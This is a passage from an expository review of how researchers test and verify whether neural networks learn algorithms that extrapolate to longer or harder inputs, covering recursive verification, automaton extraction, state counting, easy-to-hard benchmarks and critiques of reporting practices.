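Every test stops at some length, and a network could start to fail one symbol later. A lemma in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) quantifies this for controllers with a finite number of internal states. If a correct procedure needs *k* states, a controller with (*m* + 2)*k* states can match it on every input up to size *m* and still get some input of size *m* + 1 wrong. It uses the extra states to count, and goes wrong when the count reaches *m* + 1. For a procedure with 10 states, a controller with 1,020 states can be correct on every input up to size 100 and fail at size 101. No test at sizes up to 100 can distinguish that controller from the correct procedure.

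Finite evidence can be enough if the list of candidates is limited. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) considers a learner that works through a fixed list of functions and keeps the first one that fits its training data. Only finitely many functions come before the correct one, and each disagrees with it on some string, so training data up to a certain length rules them all out. Neural networks are not trained this way, so a tester needs another way to narrow down what a network might be doing, such as examining the procedure itself.

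### Proof by recursion

*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) uses the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, in which an LSTM calls smaller programs. At each step, the LSTM's input is the current program, the program's arguments and a few values that its pointers mark on a scratch pad. The LSTM then either calls another program or returns to the program that called the current one. Some programs are basic actions, such as writing a digit or moving a pointer, which ordinary code carries out exactly.

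For addition, the main program, ADD, calls one program that adds a single column and another that moves the pointers one column to the left. In the original version, ADD repeats these two calls until no columns are left. Its LSTM state carries over from column to column, so a 500-digit sum takes the LSTM through a much longer sequence of steps than any in training, and running it is the only way to find out what it will do.

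Cai and colleagues changed the training examples so that ADD handles one column and then calls itself. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter resets its LSTM state to zero at every call, so each new ADD starts with no state from the columns already added and takes the same few steps however many remain.

The limit on steps per call makes a proof possible, because only finitely many sequences of step inputs can occur within one call. Cai and colleagues collected these sequences in a set, V, by following the correct program, P, from every observation it could start with. They then ran the trained network, M, on a "verification set" of problems that together take P through every sequence in V, and checked that each of M's steps matched P's, so that M(i) = P(i) for every i in V.

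One check per sequence is enough because the network always responds to the same sequence in the same way. A longer problem only strings together more of the calls already checked, so the network must solve it too. Most of the Neural GPUs that Price and colleagues trained failed on a 30-step carry, but here such a carry only repeats the same few cases.

The table below shows what they verified. Topological sorting orders the points of a graph so that every arrow points forward. Bubble sort and quicksort are standard ways to sort a list.

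| Task | Training examples | Verification set | Longest random test of the recursive network | Non-recursive network on random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 sums of up to 3 digits | 20,181 sums | 5,000 digits | no failures up to 5,000 digits |
| Bubble sort (modified) | 3 lists of 6 or 7 items | 1 list of 10 items | 70 items | 100% at 5 items, 0% at 9 |
| Topological sort | 6 graphs of 5 or 7 points | 73 graphs | 120 points | no failures up to 120 points |
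| Quicksort | 4 lists of 5 items | 1 list of 10 items | 70 items | 73% at 11 items, 0% at 70 |

The recursive networks passed every test in the table. The non-recursive ones also passed every test for addition and topological sorting, so random tests couldn't distinguish the two kinds on those tasks. When Cai and colleagues trained both kinds on just five single-digit sums, only the recursive network could add long numbers made up of those digit pairs.

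A proof of this kind also makes best-of-N reporting harmless. A group could train 729 networks and keep whichever one passes verification, and the guarantee for that network would be as strong as if it were the only one trained. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 728, but the group could check them the same way.

This kind of proof requires someone to already have the algorithm. Cai and colleagues trained on the correct program's step-by-step execution traces, and they needed the same program to work out V. If they had left a possible sequence out of V, the proof would have been incomplete. For addition, they assumed that both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros. They say both assumptions can be removed, though removing at least the second would require a slightly larger verification set. Leading zeros caused many of the failures that Price and colleagues found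 in multiplication, so assumptions like these need stating.

Whether a proof is feasible can depend on small design choices. Cai and colleagues' first bubble sort network took the values it was sorting as input, which created so many cases that they replaced the values with a signal for which of two items was larger. They also dropped an early version of quicksort that generalised just as well in practice, because its cases were too hard to work out. The network also has to receive exact symbols. With handwritten digits or recorded speech, the number of different cases could be infinite, and they considered their procedure inadequate for such tasks.

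Later researchers have built the finite set of cases into the network itself. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, forced a network to represent each step of a computation with a finite set of predefined states. They report perfect test scores on several algorithms and a proof that the learned procedures are correct on any test data, but they too trained on the correct algorithm's state transitions. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes training a neural controller, converting it into a discrete model by a fixed rule, and verifying that the discrete model agrees exactly with the target algorithm. This certificate extends to the neural network only under further assumptions about the network's stability.

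### Extracting an automaton and looking for disagreements

By 2017, it was possible to work out what some recurrent networks had learned, although Kant's 2018 survey called this practically impossible for neural networks. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) took networks trained to accept or reject strings and extracted finite automata from them. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. It accepts a string if it ends in one of the states marked as accepting. A reader can use the table to see how the automaton treats strings of any length.

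Weiss and colleagues used L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton by putting two kinds of question to a teacher. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, which the trained network can answer directly. The second is whether a proposed automaton is right and, if not, which string it gets wrong. An exact answer to that is probably out of reach for a neural network, so they approximated it in four steps:

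1. Divide the network's internal states, which are long lists of numbers, into regions, and treat each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. At the start there is only one region.
2. Explore the rough automaton and L\*'s proposal side by side until they disagree about a string.
3. Run the network on that string. If L\*'s proposal was wrong, give L\* the string so that it can build a better one. If the rough automaton was wrong, split one of its regions.
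4. Repeat until the two automata agree or the time runs out.

The proposed automaton and the network actually disagree on every string that is returned to L\*. If the network also misclassifies the string under the intended language's rules, the test set missed that error.

Weiss and colleagues trained one of their LSTMs to recognise simple email addresses. It scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and on 2,000 test strings. The search took 1.6 seconds to find that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The network also accepted "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample beyond the one they had supplied at the start.

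By the 3/N rule, 2,000 correct answers put the error rate below about 0.15%, but only for strings like those in the test set. Half of those strings were valid addresses, and the other half were valid addresses with a few random changes. The shortest valid address the generator could produce has nine characters, so a six-character string like "25.net" could appear only if the random changes removed at least three characters.

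A second network was trained to accept strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them, and it too had perfect training and test scores. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed the correct automaton. Had Weiss and colleagues stopped there, they would have concluded that the network had learned the language, but after another 85 seconds the search found that the network accepted "aca11", whose only digit is 1.

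They also trained networks on balanced parentheses, a language that no finite automaton can recognise at every depth. L\* proposed automata that handled deeper and deeper nesting, and for one of the two networks the guided search eventually found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Random sampling found no such string, and in the same 400 seconds it got L\* to a nesting depth of only 2 for that network, compared with 8 for the guided search.

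On simpler languages, the extraction often confirmed that training had worked. Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven of the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1, in under two seconds each. In 36 of 54 experiments on randomly generated languages, the extracted language was exactly the one the network had trained on.

A counterexample is conclusive, but an extraction that ends without one is strong evidence, not proof. Weiss and colleagues point out that the two automata can agree with each other and still differ from the network. In one of the 54 experiments, the search accepted a two-state automaton that turned out to be a poor match.

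The approach suits recurrent networks that classify strings and behave like a small automaton. It works on networks with hundreds of internal values. But when a network has learned something messy, the automaton grows to hundreds or thousands of states and the search runs out of time. The approach doesn't carry over directly to the Neural GPU, because its grid of numbers grows with the input.

Researchers were still extending automaton extraction in 2025. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents an algorithm for networks with very large or infinite sets of input symbols, such as decimal numbers. The algorithm learns from records of the network's behaviour, without querying a teacher. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a simpler rule, which treats two internal states as the same if they are very close together, and applies it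 to networks that read a stream of bits and report whether the number of 1s so far is odd.

### Counting internal states

An algorithm for inputs of any length must have a fixed number of internal states, the property Robinson (2020) examined in *Progress Extrapolating Algorithmic Learning to Arbitrary Sequence Lengths*. To stop small numerical errors from building up on long inputs, he rounded a trained network's values after each iteration to a few evenly spaced levels, such as −1, 0 and 1. He began with two levels and added more until the rounded network did as well as the original on sequences of length 30. Two to five levels were often enough.

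Rounding also makes the states countable. For the Neural GPU, Robinson counted the distinct combinations of values that a single grid cell could hold at the start of an iteration. He compared it with a network of his own design, whose read and write heads move along a separate memory by less than one position per step. For that network, he counted the combinations of current input, stored state and value read from memory, but not the full contents of the memory, which may grow with the input. For each sequence length, he ran more sequences until the count stopped rising.

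When deciding whether parentheses match, the network with localized memory had 76 states at every length tested. In the Neural GPU, the number of states grew exponentially with length (R² = 0.9988 for an exponential fit). The reported results for binary addition were similar.

The number of states in use can't grow like this forever. A cell that holds 48 numbers, each rounded to one of three levels, has 3^48 possible states, or about 8 × 10^22. If the number in use doubled with every ten extra symbols, the cell would run out of states before length 800. The network could also fail much earlier, because longer inputs keep producing states that never occurred in training. A constant count is a much better sign, because if short inputs already produce every situation that can arise in a procedure, a network that acts correctly in all of them will be correct at every length. *How Finite Brains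 Generalize Without Bound* proves a version of this by induction over steps, and the proof by Cai and colleagues rests on the same idea.

Robinson trained on sequences of 8 to 20 symbols and tested on sequences of 900, the longest that fit into memory for all of his networks. He included sums with long carries, taken from Price and colleagues.

| Network | Copying | Random sums | Sums with long carries | Matching parentheses |
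|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural GPU | 100% | 97% | 98.5% | 96.99% |
| Neural GPU, rounded | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Localized memory | 58% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Localized memory, rounded | 58% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Localized memory, rounded, with extra training term | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The extra training term in the last row penalises values far from the nearest rounding level. Without it, the localized-memory network needed so many levels for copying that rounding made no difference.

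These scores have the weaknesses described in earlier sections. Robinson doesn't give the number of runs or test cases, or say whether a sum counts as correct only if every bit is right. The evidence that a growing number of states causes the failures is also mixed. The rounded Neural GPU's state count grew on addition too, yet it made no errors at length 900. Growth may be a sign that a network will fail at some length, without indicating at what length. Robinson cautions that the count might level off on longer inputs and that it may not cause the errors.

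The counts also come from samples, so they could miss a state that only a very rare input produces. A network with 76 constant states could still do the wrong thing in one of them, but 76 is few enough that someone could compare each one with what a correct procedure would do. Robinson left a mathematical demonstration of this kind to future work.

### Fifteen runs tested at level 1,000

The most thorough of these studies to rely on sampled inputs is *Evolutionary Training and Abstraction Yields Algorithmic Generalization of Neural Computers* (Tanneberg, Rueckert and Peters, 2021). Its network learns only which data to fetch and which operation to apply. Separate modules, trained beforehand or written by hand, perform the operations, such as adding two bits or comparing two numbers. The part that learns the algorithm has only 300 to 650 weights.

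The experiments covered 11 tasks, including searching, planning, addition, sorting and copying, with 15 networks trained on each. Difficulty rose in levels during training, up to level 10. For addition, the level is the number of bits in each number. Each network was then tested at levels 100, 500 and 1,000, usually on 50 problems per level.

On 7 of the 11 tasks, all 15 runs solved every test problem. On the other four, 14 runs did so for copying, 12 for repeated copying, 12 for addition and 11 for sorting. Sorting a list at level 1,000 takes over a million steps, all of which have to be right.

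If 15 of 15 runs succeed, the true success rate is probably at least 78% (95% confidence interval). The evidence about any single network is weaker, since a network that solves 50 problems without an error could still have an error rate of up to about 6% at that level.

For each task, the share of perfect runs stayed the same as the test length increased tenfold, from level 100 to 500 to 1,000. Every failing run had passed all the training levels.

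Some of the success comes from help that a user may not have. Tanneberg and colleagues scored each candidate network by how many consecutive steps it got right, so they needed to know the correct data and operation at each step, much as Cai and colleagues needed execution traces. Training also restarted automatically when a run got stuck, so one "run" may contain several attempts. Tanneberg and colleagues generated the problems at random and reported no test on long carries, although carries should be less difficult here because a separate module adds the bits and the network only has to store whether the last step produced a carry.

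Tanneberg and colleagues think the imperfect runs fail because the network slightly changes memory locations it has just read. These changes do no harm on short sequences, but over a long one they add up until the network makes an error. They suggest giving the network direct feedback on these changes during training, which would require even more supervision. Robinson introduced rounding to prevent this kind of drift, though he tested it on different networks.

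## Protocols in easy-to-hard studies since 2021

To verify a learned procedure, a researcher must already know the correct one, and nobody has a short correct procedure for finding the best move in a chess position. Groups that study such problems still test on samples, but since 2021 many have used the same datasets and scoring rule. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues started this line of work with *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), in which they trained networks on easy problems of three kinds and tested them on harder ones. Researchers now call this easy-to-hard generalization. Length extrapolation is the special case in which the harder problems are longer.

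### Three shared tasks

In the prefix-sum task, the input is a string of bits, and each output bit is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd. The input 1001 gives 1110. In the maze task, the network receives a picture of a maze and has to mark the path from start to finish. In the chess task, it receives a position and has to mark the squares a piece should move from and to.

| Task | Training problems | Test problems | An answer counts if |
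|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 10,000 strings of 32 bits | 10,000 strings of each longer length, 36 to 48 bits | every bit is right |
| Mazes | 50,000 mazes of 9×9 cells | 10,000 mazes of 13×13 cells | the marked path is exactly right |
| Chess puzzles | 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 | 100,000 puzzles rated above 1,385 | both squares are right |

All three tasks use sequence accuracy. In *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) released a public software package with 10,000 strings at every length from 16 to 64 bits and at 72, 128, 256 and 512, along with mazes of several sizes and the chess puzzles sorted by rating. Different groups can therefore test on the same 512-bit strings.

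The network, called a Deep Thinking network, reads the whole problem at once and then repeatedly applies one block of four layers, with the same weights each time. Unlike the Neural GPU, it can run for any number of iterations on any input, so researchers can keep the problem fixed and vary only the amount of computation. For comparison, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained feed-forward networks of equal depth, which have separate weights for each layer and cannot run extra iterations after training.

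Recurrent networks trained with 9, 10 and 11 iterations got 25%, 31% and 35% of 40-bit strings right when run for the same number of iterations. Feed-forward networks got between 22% and 25%, so recurrence made little difference at equal depth. When run for more iterations, the recurrent networks got over 90% of the longer strings right. Depth alone doesn't explain the gain, because feed-forward networks with up to 528 layers got at most 53% of 40-bit strings and 27% of 44-bit strings right. On the larger mazes, a network trained with 20 iterations solved about half, and running it for five more raised this to over 70%. On chess, extra iterations gave a modest gain.

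The longest test strings were only 1.5 times the training length, compared with 100 times for Kaiser and Sutskever. But because the test strings stayed the same and only the number of iterations changed, the experiment shows that the networks had learned a usable rule and needed more iterations to apply it.

### Accuracy that has to stay flat

Running a Deep Thinking network for extra iterations can also make it lose a correct answer it had already reached, which researchers call overthinking. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that the original design collapsed in this way, and made two changes. The first, called recall, feeds the original problem back into the block at every iteration, so the network always has access to it. The second, progressive training, runs the network for a random number of iterations from which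 it learns nothing, then trains it to reach the solution within a further random number. This keeps the network from relying on a step that happens only at a particular iteration, such as the fifth. The table shows the results of progressive training with and without recall. All networks trained on 32-bit strings or 9×9 mazes.

| Network | 512-bit strings solved | 59×59 mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
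| Feed-forward | 0% | 0% |
| Original Deep Thinking network | 0% | 0% |
| With progressive training | 11.3% | 0% |
| With recall | 96.2% | 82.7% |
| With both | 97.1% | 97.3% |

The feed-forward network was certain to score zero on 512-bit strings. It has 124 layers, the depth of a 30-iteration network, and each layer passes information only one position along the string, but the last output bit depends on the first input bit, 511 positions away. The comparison with the original Deep Thinking network is more informative, because that network could run for as long as it needed and still solved none of the strings.

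Bansal and colleagues also tested their network on 100 mazes of 201×201 cells, and it solved 74 (95% confidence interval 64% to 82%). Of the 26 it missed, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. Symbol accuracy would have been above 99.999%. They show one solved 801×801 maze, which took 20,000 iterations, but give no success rate at that size.

Bansal and colleagues held that a good network should keep its accuracy as it runs for more iterations. This is useful in practice because nobody knows in advance how many iterations a hard problem needs. If accuracy rises and stays level, the user can pick a large number, but if it later falls, the user has to stop at the right iteration, and finding that iteration requires problems with known answers. The requirement is also a mild test of whether the network has learned an algorithm, since a correct procedure that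 has found the path through a maze should not then lose it.

They also interfered with the computation. On 13×13 mazes, they added random noise to the network's internal values after one iteration, replaced those values with zeros, or swapped them after 50 iterations with the values from a different maze. Networks without recall solved none of the mazes after any of these changes. Networks with recall and progressive training still solved practically all of them, in a few more iterations than usual. In another test, they flipped one input bit after a network had solved a 48-bit string. The network corrected its answer in time proportional to the number of output bits that had to change, so it took longer when the flipped bit was near the start. A procedure that works along the string would behave the same way.

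These tests resemble the long-carry problems that Price and colleagues built, except that the researchers change the state of the computation rather than the problem. The tests' weakness is that Bansal and colleagues used small problems, 13×13 mazes and short strings, which were close to the training range and which the networks already solved almost perfectly.

### Which runs and which iterations count

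The newer studies report averages over several runs, which is a clear improvement on reporting the best of 729, but the averages don't include every run. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote that prefix-sum training was unstable and that they saved only networks with 100% accuracy on the training data. They gave averages and standard errors over "several trials" but didn't report how many trials they used or how many networks they discarded.

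Bansal and colleagues were more open about exclusions. They dropped every network with less than 99% training accuracy, which removed 6 of 20 prefix-sum networks in one group (progressive training without recall), one in five of the maze networks with recall, and about half of the chess networks. Such exclusions can change an average substantially. Their best maze design solved 97.3% of the 59×59 mazes. If one in five of its runs had been dropped and would have solved none, the average over all runs would be 78%. The true average lies between these figures, but the published tables don't include enough information to calculate it.

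Discarding networks that haven't fitted their training data is still much easier to defend than choosing a winner on long inputs, because it uses only easy problems. A user whose maze network fails this check can train another, and would need about 1.25 attempts on average. Chess takes more computation, because each attempt took Bansal and colleagues between 24 and 48 hours on four graphics processors, and half of the attempts failed. The average accuracy of the remaining networks describes what a user gets after retraining as often as necessary, so readers also need the share of discarded runs to know how many attempts to expect. Bansal and colleagues also seem not to have applied the rule to every group, since the feed-forward chess networks averaged only 96.9% on their training data, below the cutoff.

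A fair test also depends on how researchers choose among checkpoints, the versions of a network saved during training. Bansal and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on the fifth of the easy data that they had held back from training, so long inputs played no part in this choice. Long inputs did play a part in earlier choices, because the researchers justified the width of the prefix-sum network (400 channels) and the 30 training iterations with plots of accuracy on 512-bit strings, the same length as in the headline result. They chose the weight given to progressive training by a coarse grid search and don't state which data they used for it.

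A recurrent network also gives an answer at every iteration, so evaluators have to choose which one to score. Schwarzschild and colleagues took the iteration at which the network was most confident. A user can do the same, since this doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it can hide overthinking, because a network that is right and confident at iteration 20 keeps its score whatever it does later. Bansal and colleagues applied the confidence rule only to the older networks and scored their own on the plain output. However, their tables report the peak of each accuracy curve, which can be found only by using the test answers. Reporting the peak makes almost no difference for a flat curve but is generous to one that rises and then collapses, so it mostly favors the designs they were arguing against.

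### Inputs and sizes

The strings are still random bits, as in 2015, but random bits test prefix sums better than they test addition. Random sums rarely contain long carries, whereas flipping the first bit of a string changes every bit of its prefix sum. Each random 512-bit string therefore requires information to travel its full length.

Random sampling almost never produces strings with very long runs of zeros. The longest run of zeros in a random 512-bit string is about eight on average, and the chance that any of 10,000 such strings contains a run of 30 is about 0.2%. A network has to keep its count through a run of zeros in which every position looks the same, and networks have had trouble copying strings of repeated symbols. Testing a handful of strings with a single 1 followed by hundreds of 0s would have shown whether long runs cause trouble here too.

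The mazes all come from one generator, which starts with a grid that has a wall on every boundary and removes walls in a depth-first search until every cell is connected. This leaves exactly one route between any two points. Larger mazes are built the same way, so they also have no loops. The chess puzzles come from games that people played, so they are more varied.

Groups that share datasets can still choose convenient sizes from those available. In an appendix experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained maze networks with a different penalty, one that grows with the number of iterations. These networks fitted the 9×9 training mazes and solved 93.8% of the 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 mazes. If testing had stopped at 33×33, the paper would have reported strong extrapolation to nearly four times the training width.

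### When other groups retrain the networks

Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, trained the recall network 30 times on 32-bit strings, with 32 channels where Bansal and colleagues had used 400. Only 2 of the 30 runs got more than 90% of 512-bit strings right. The others fell short because the network's internal values grew as it iterated. Even slight growth at each iteration can, over hundreds of iterations, make the values too large for the computer to represent, and this problem may never have appeared in training with 30 iterations.

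Their remedy is to build the network so that the block, G, is a contraction. For a fixed problem x and any two internal states a and b,

‖G(a, x) − G(b, x)‖ ≤ K‖a − b‖, with K < 1.

Each iteration multiplies the distance between two states by at most K. With K = 0.99, a difference between them shrinks to less than 1% after 500 iterations. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the iteration settles into a single state that does not depend on where it started. Noise or values from another maze therefore can't have a lasting effect on such a network, and running it for longer can't make it drift. Bansal and colleagues had tested these properties on a few kinds of disturbance. Here they follow from the construction, as far as the limit on K, which the software estimates numerically, holds in practice.

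With this change, 28 of 30 runs passed 90%. The theorem does not rule out failures like the other two, because it does not guarantee that the resting state is the right answer, and a network can settle quickly and permanently on a wrong path.

Bear and colleagues plotted all 30 runs for each design, including the failures. Their comparison is less even than the counts suggest. They write that they chose 32 channels to emphasise how well their design does at small widths, and they gave progressive training half the weight that Bansal and colleagues had found best for this task. The finding still matters to users, since the older design works at one width and mostly fails at another. In a separate test with ten runs per width, some narrow networks never learned the task, and the wide ones had sudden jumps in training error from which some never recovered.

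They also changed the maze task. When trained on 9×9 mazes, their design often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger ones, so they trained on 17×17 mazes and tested on 33×33. The change was sensible, since Delétang and colleagues had found a similar threshold in the training range for reversing strings, but it makes the result hard to compare with the 2022 results on 59×59 mazes.

In the travelling salesman experiment, the score was average tour length, which is not all or nothing, and the network was built so that every output is a valid tour. It was trained on 15 cities and tested on 30. Its tours were 40% longer than those of a simple rule that always goes to the nearest unvisited city when there were 15 cities, and 72% longer when there were 30. Random tours were much worse, so the network had learned something that carried over to the larger size, but its disadvantage against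 the simple rule grew, which a comparison with random tours alone would not have shown.

Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, retrained the recall network again. Their method adds a second network during training, a critic that learns to tell the first network's answers from slightly blurred versions of the correct ones, while the first network learns to make this difficult. For networks trained on 9×9 mazes and tested on 31×31 mazes, they report 73.9% ± 26.0 for the recall network with ordinary training, 75.0% ± 16.7 with progressive training, and 99.9% ± 0.1 with the critic.

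The spread is more informative than the averages. Tran and colleagues write that one ordinary run nearly solved the task and another levelled off around 47.9%. The published average and spread are exactly what two runs at 47.9% and 99.9% would give. If each figure comes from only two or three runs, the critic's advantage on mazes is uncertain. If half of all ordinary runs succeed, two runs would both succeed by chance a quarter of the time, and three would all succeed an eighth of the time.

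Their figures are also hard to reconcile with the 97% that Bansal and colleagues reported for progressive training on mazes nearly twice as wide. Tran and colleagues used a smaller block, with two layers instead of four, and don't mention discarding runs that failed to fit the training data. Either could explain the gap, or it could be chance, since the result of any single training run is hard to predict with this design.

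On chess, they report both the best accuracy at any iteration and the accuracy after 50 iterations. The networks had trained with 30.

| Training | Best accuracy at any iteration | Accuracy after 50 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.8% | 0.9% |
| Progressive | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| With critic | 84.8% | 11.1% |
| With critic and progressive | 83.6% | 83.5% |

The critic has the better result in the first column and a much worse one in the second. Reporting only peak results would have favored a network that loses most of its correct answers within 20 further iterations. In a sample of 512 puzzles, the network with ordinary training found the right move at some iteration in about 85% of them, but it had lost all of those answers by the end.

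The four studies differ most in the choices that the next table lists.

| Study | Runs per result | Runs left out | Iteration scored | Data for choosing checkpoints | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | "several" | prefix-sum networks below 100% on training data | most confident | not stated | 48 bits after 32; 13×13 mazes after 9×9 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 20 in one prefix-sum group | below 99% on training data | peak, with full curves | easy problems | 512 bits after 32; 201×201 mazes after 9×9 |
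| Bear and colleagues | 30 (strings), 14 (mazes), 6 (chess) | none mentioned | full curves | easy problems | 512 bits after 32; 33×33 mazes after 17×17 |
| Tran and colleagues | apparently 2 or 3 | none mentioned | peak and final | easy problems, except for Sudoku | 31×31 mazes after 9×9 |

### Harder puzzles of the same size

Tran and colleagues also made a Sudoku benchmark with a fixed grid size. They took solved 9×9 grids and hid 20% of the cells (about 16 of 81) for training and 30%, 40% or 50% for testing. The share of hidden cells is a difficulty axis, a measurable way in which problems get harder. They used a Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that repeatedly revises a draft of its answer.

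With ordinary training, the network scored 95.5% on Sudokus with 30% of cells hidden, 78.1% at 40% and 32.3% at 50%. With the critic, it scored 96.0%, 81.4% and 37.5%. Doubling the depth from 42 layers to 84 raised the score at 50% by only 0.3 points with ordinary training and 1 point with the critic. Extra iterations had turned failure into success on prefix sums, because a longer string needs more of the same steps. A Sudoku with few clues may need a different kind of step, such as trying a digit and taking it back. Tran and colleagues agree, and write that their networks have no explicit way to check an answer or backtrack.

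The benchmark's Sudoku scores are harder to interpret because checkpoints were chosen on validation puzzles with the same share of hidden cells as the test puzzles. The networks trained only on easy puzzles, but choosing which version to report required solved hard puzzles, a milder form of the old selection problem.

Hiding cells at random can also leave a puzzle with more than one solution. Suppose the four cells where two rows and two columns cross lie in only two 3×3 boxes, and hold 3 and 7 in one row and 7 and 3 in the other. Swapping the digits gives another valid grid, so if all four cells are hidden, both grids solve the puzzle. Any given group of four cells is completely hidden about 6% of the time when half the grid is hidden, and less than 0.2% of the time when 20% is hidden. The benchmark accepts only the original grid, so a valid second solution would count as wrong. Some of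 the drop from 95% to 32% may therefore come from ambiguous puzzles. Running a Sudoku solver over the test set would show how much, and would let the researchers remove those puzzles, as Shojaee and colleagues did with the impossible River Crossing puzzles.

### Language models and human labels of difficulty

Chess was the exception among the original three tasks because its board never grows. Its difficulty ratings come from the chess site Lichess, which adjusts a puzzle's rating each time a player solves or fails it. Schwarzschild and colleagues conceded that such ratings may be a poor measure of how much computation a puzzle takes. Bansal and colleagues and later Bear and colleagues both found an apparent ceiling on the hardest puzzles, which neither group could explain. Studies of language models rely on human difficulty labels of this kind throughout.

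Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked whether easy questions are enough to prepare a language model for hard ones. They measured difficulty in seven ways on four sets of questions, from primary-school science to university-level mathematics and computer science. Six of the measures are based on human judgement or the text itself: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how poorly other models answer the question. The measures agreed poorly, so a question could be hard on one and easy on another, but accuracy fell as difficulty rose on all of them.

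They compared three versions of a model on the same hard questions: one that had seen no examples, one trained on easy examples, and one trained on hard examples. The "training" was often no more than ten worked examples in the prompt. Their score, the supervision gap recovered, is

(accuracy after easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy with none).

For Llama-2-70b, an open model with 70 billion weights, the score was usually between 70% and 100%, averaged over five random choices of training examples, so easy examples were nearly as good as hard ones. Hase and colleagues also tested a wider gap in difficulty, using school science questions to prepare the model for university questions. The score was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

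A score of 80% here means something different from solving 80% of mazes. Suppose a model answers 40% of the hard questions correctly with no examples, 48% after easy examples and 50% after hard ones. The easy examples recover 80% of the gap between no examples and hard ones, but the model still misses more than half of the questions. Because the gap is only ten points, a one-point change in accuracy after easy examples moves the score by ten points. The ratio suits Hase and colleagues' question of whether collecting hard examples is worth the cost, but it can't show whether a model has learned a procedure that extends beyond its training.

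A larger difference is what the model was trained on beforehand. The Deep Thinking networks started from random weights, so 32 bits was the longest string they had been trained on. Llama-2-70b had already been trained on a vast amount of text, very likely including university problems, and Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the test questions were in its training data. They interpret their result as easy examples drawing out knowledge the model already had, and they don't claim to have taught it new skills. There is no training range in the earlier sense, because nobody knows the hardest problems the model had already been trained on.

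Human labels also limit the tests researchers can build. Anyone can generate a 512-bit string or a 201×201 maze with its solution, but Hase and colleagues had only 603 university-level questions in one of their sets, and they kept training to 160 examples to leave enough for testing. The hardest questions are also the most likely to be mislabelled. Hase and colleagues simulated this by mislabelling hard training examples at twice the rate of easy ones, and found that easy examples became better training data than hard ones once 10% of the easy examples and 20% of the hard ones were mislabelled.

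Later results are less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) replaced human difficulty labels with estimates based on which questions models answered correctly. It calculated these using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The study sorted the questions of six benchmarks into ten levels, trained models on some levels and tested them on others. Performance fell significantly as training and test levels moved apart in either direction, so training on hard questions did not prepare models well for easy ones either. Hase and colleagues had seen a decline only at their widest gap. Ten narrow levels can show a gradual decline that a split into "easy" and "hard" would obscure. However, this method rates any question that models tend to fail as hard, and some of those questions may be hard only because their wording is unclear.

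Tran and colleagues trace this question to a 2024 paper by Zhiqing Sun and others, who asked how models trained only on problems people can label could solve harder ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports agreement with Sun's findings on planning tasks. It computes difficulty from the task itself, which makes it closer to the maze and string experiments than to studies that use school grades. The researchers trained Qwen models on 802 tasks of complexity 14 or lower and tested them on harder ones. Every training method except plain imitation of worked answers improved the models on the harder tasks. A form of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, did best. The models generalized more easily to harder tasks of the same form than to tasks that required the same procedure but were written in a different form.

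## Varying the structure of test problems as well as their size

The mazes in the shared easy-to-hard datasets vary in size but have the same basic structure. None has a loop, and the path always starts at a dead end, a cell with only one open neighbour. A network could depend on either property and still solve larger mazes. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested two published maze solvers on mazes that varied in size, kind of starting cell and number of loops.

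One solver, DT-Net, is the recurrent network that Bansal and colleagues trained with recall and progressive training. The other, PI-Net, is an implicit network that Anil and colleagues published in 2022. An implicit network uses a search program to look for an internal state that its block leaves unchanged, and reads its answer from that state, so the number of times the block runs isn't fixed. Each solver has about 780,000 weights and was trained on the shared 9×9 mazes.

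### Size, starting cell and loops

Knutson and colleagues first tested each solver on 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, from 9×9 to 99×99. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every maze. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes and declined above 59×59. Running either network for longer never lowered its accuracy.

PI-Net's result depended on how much the search program was allowed to store about its earlier steps. With this limit at 40, apparently the original value, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze, so Knutson and colleagues raised it to 1,000. Someone who had kept the old value would have concluded that the same trained network hardly extrapolates.

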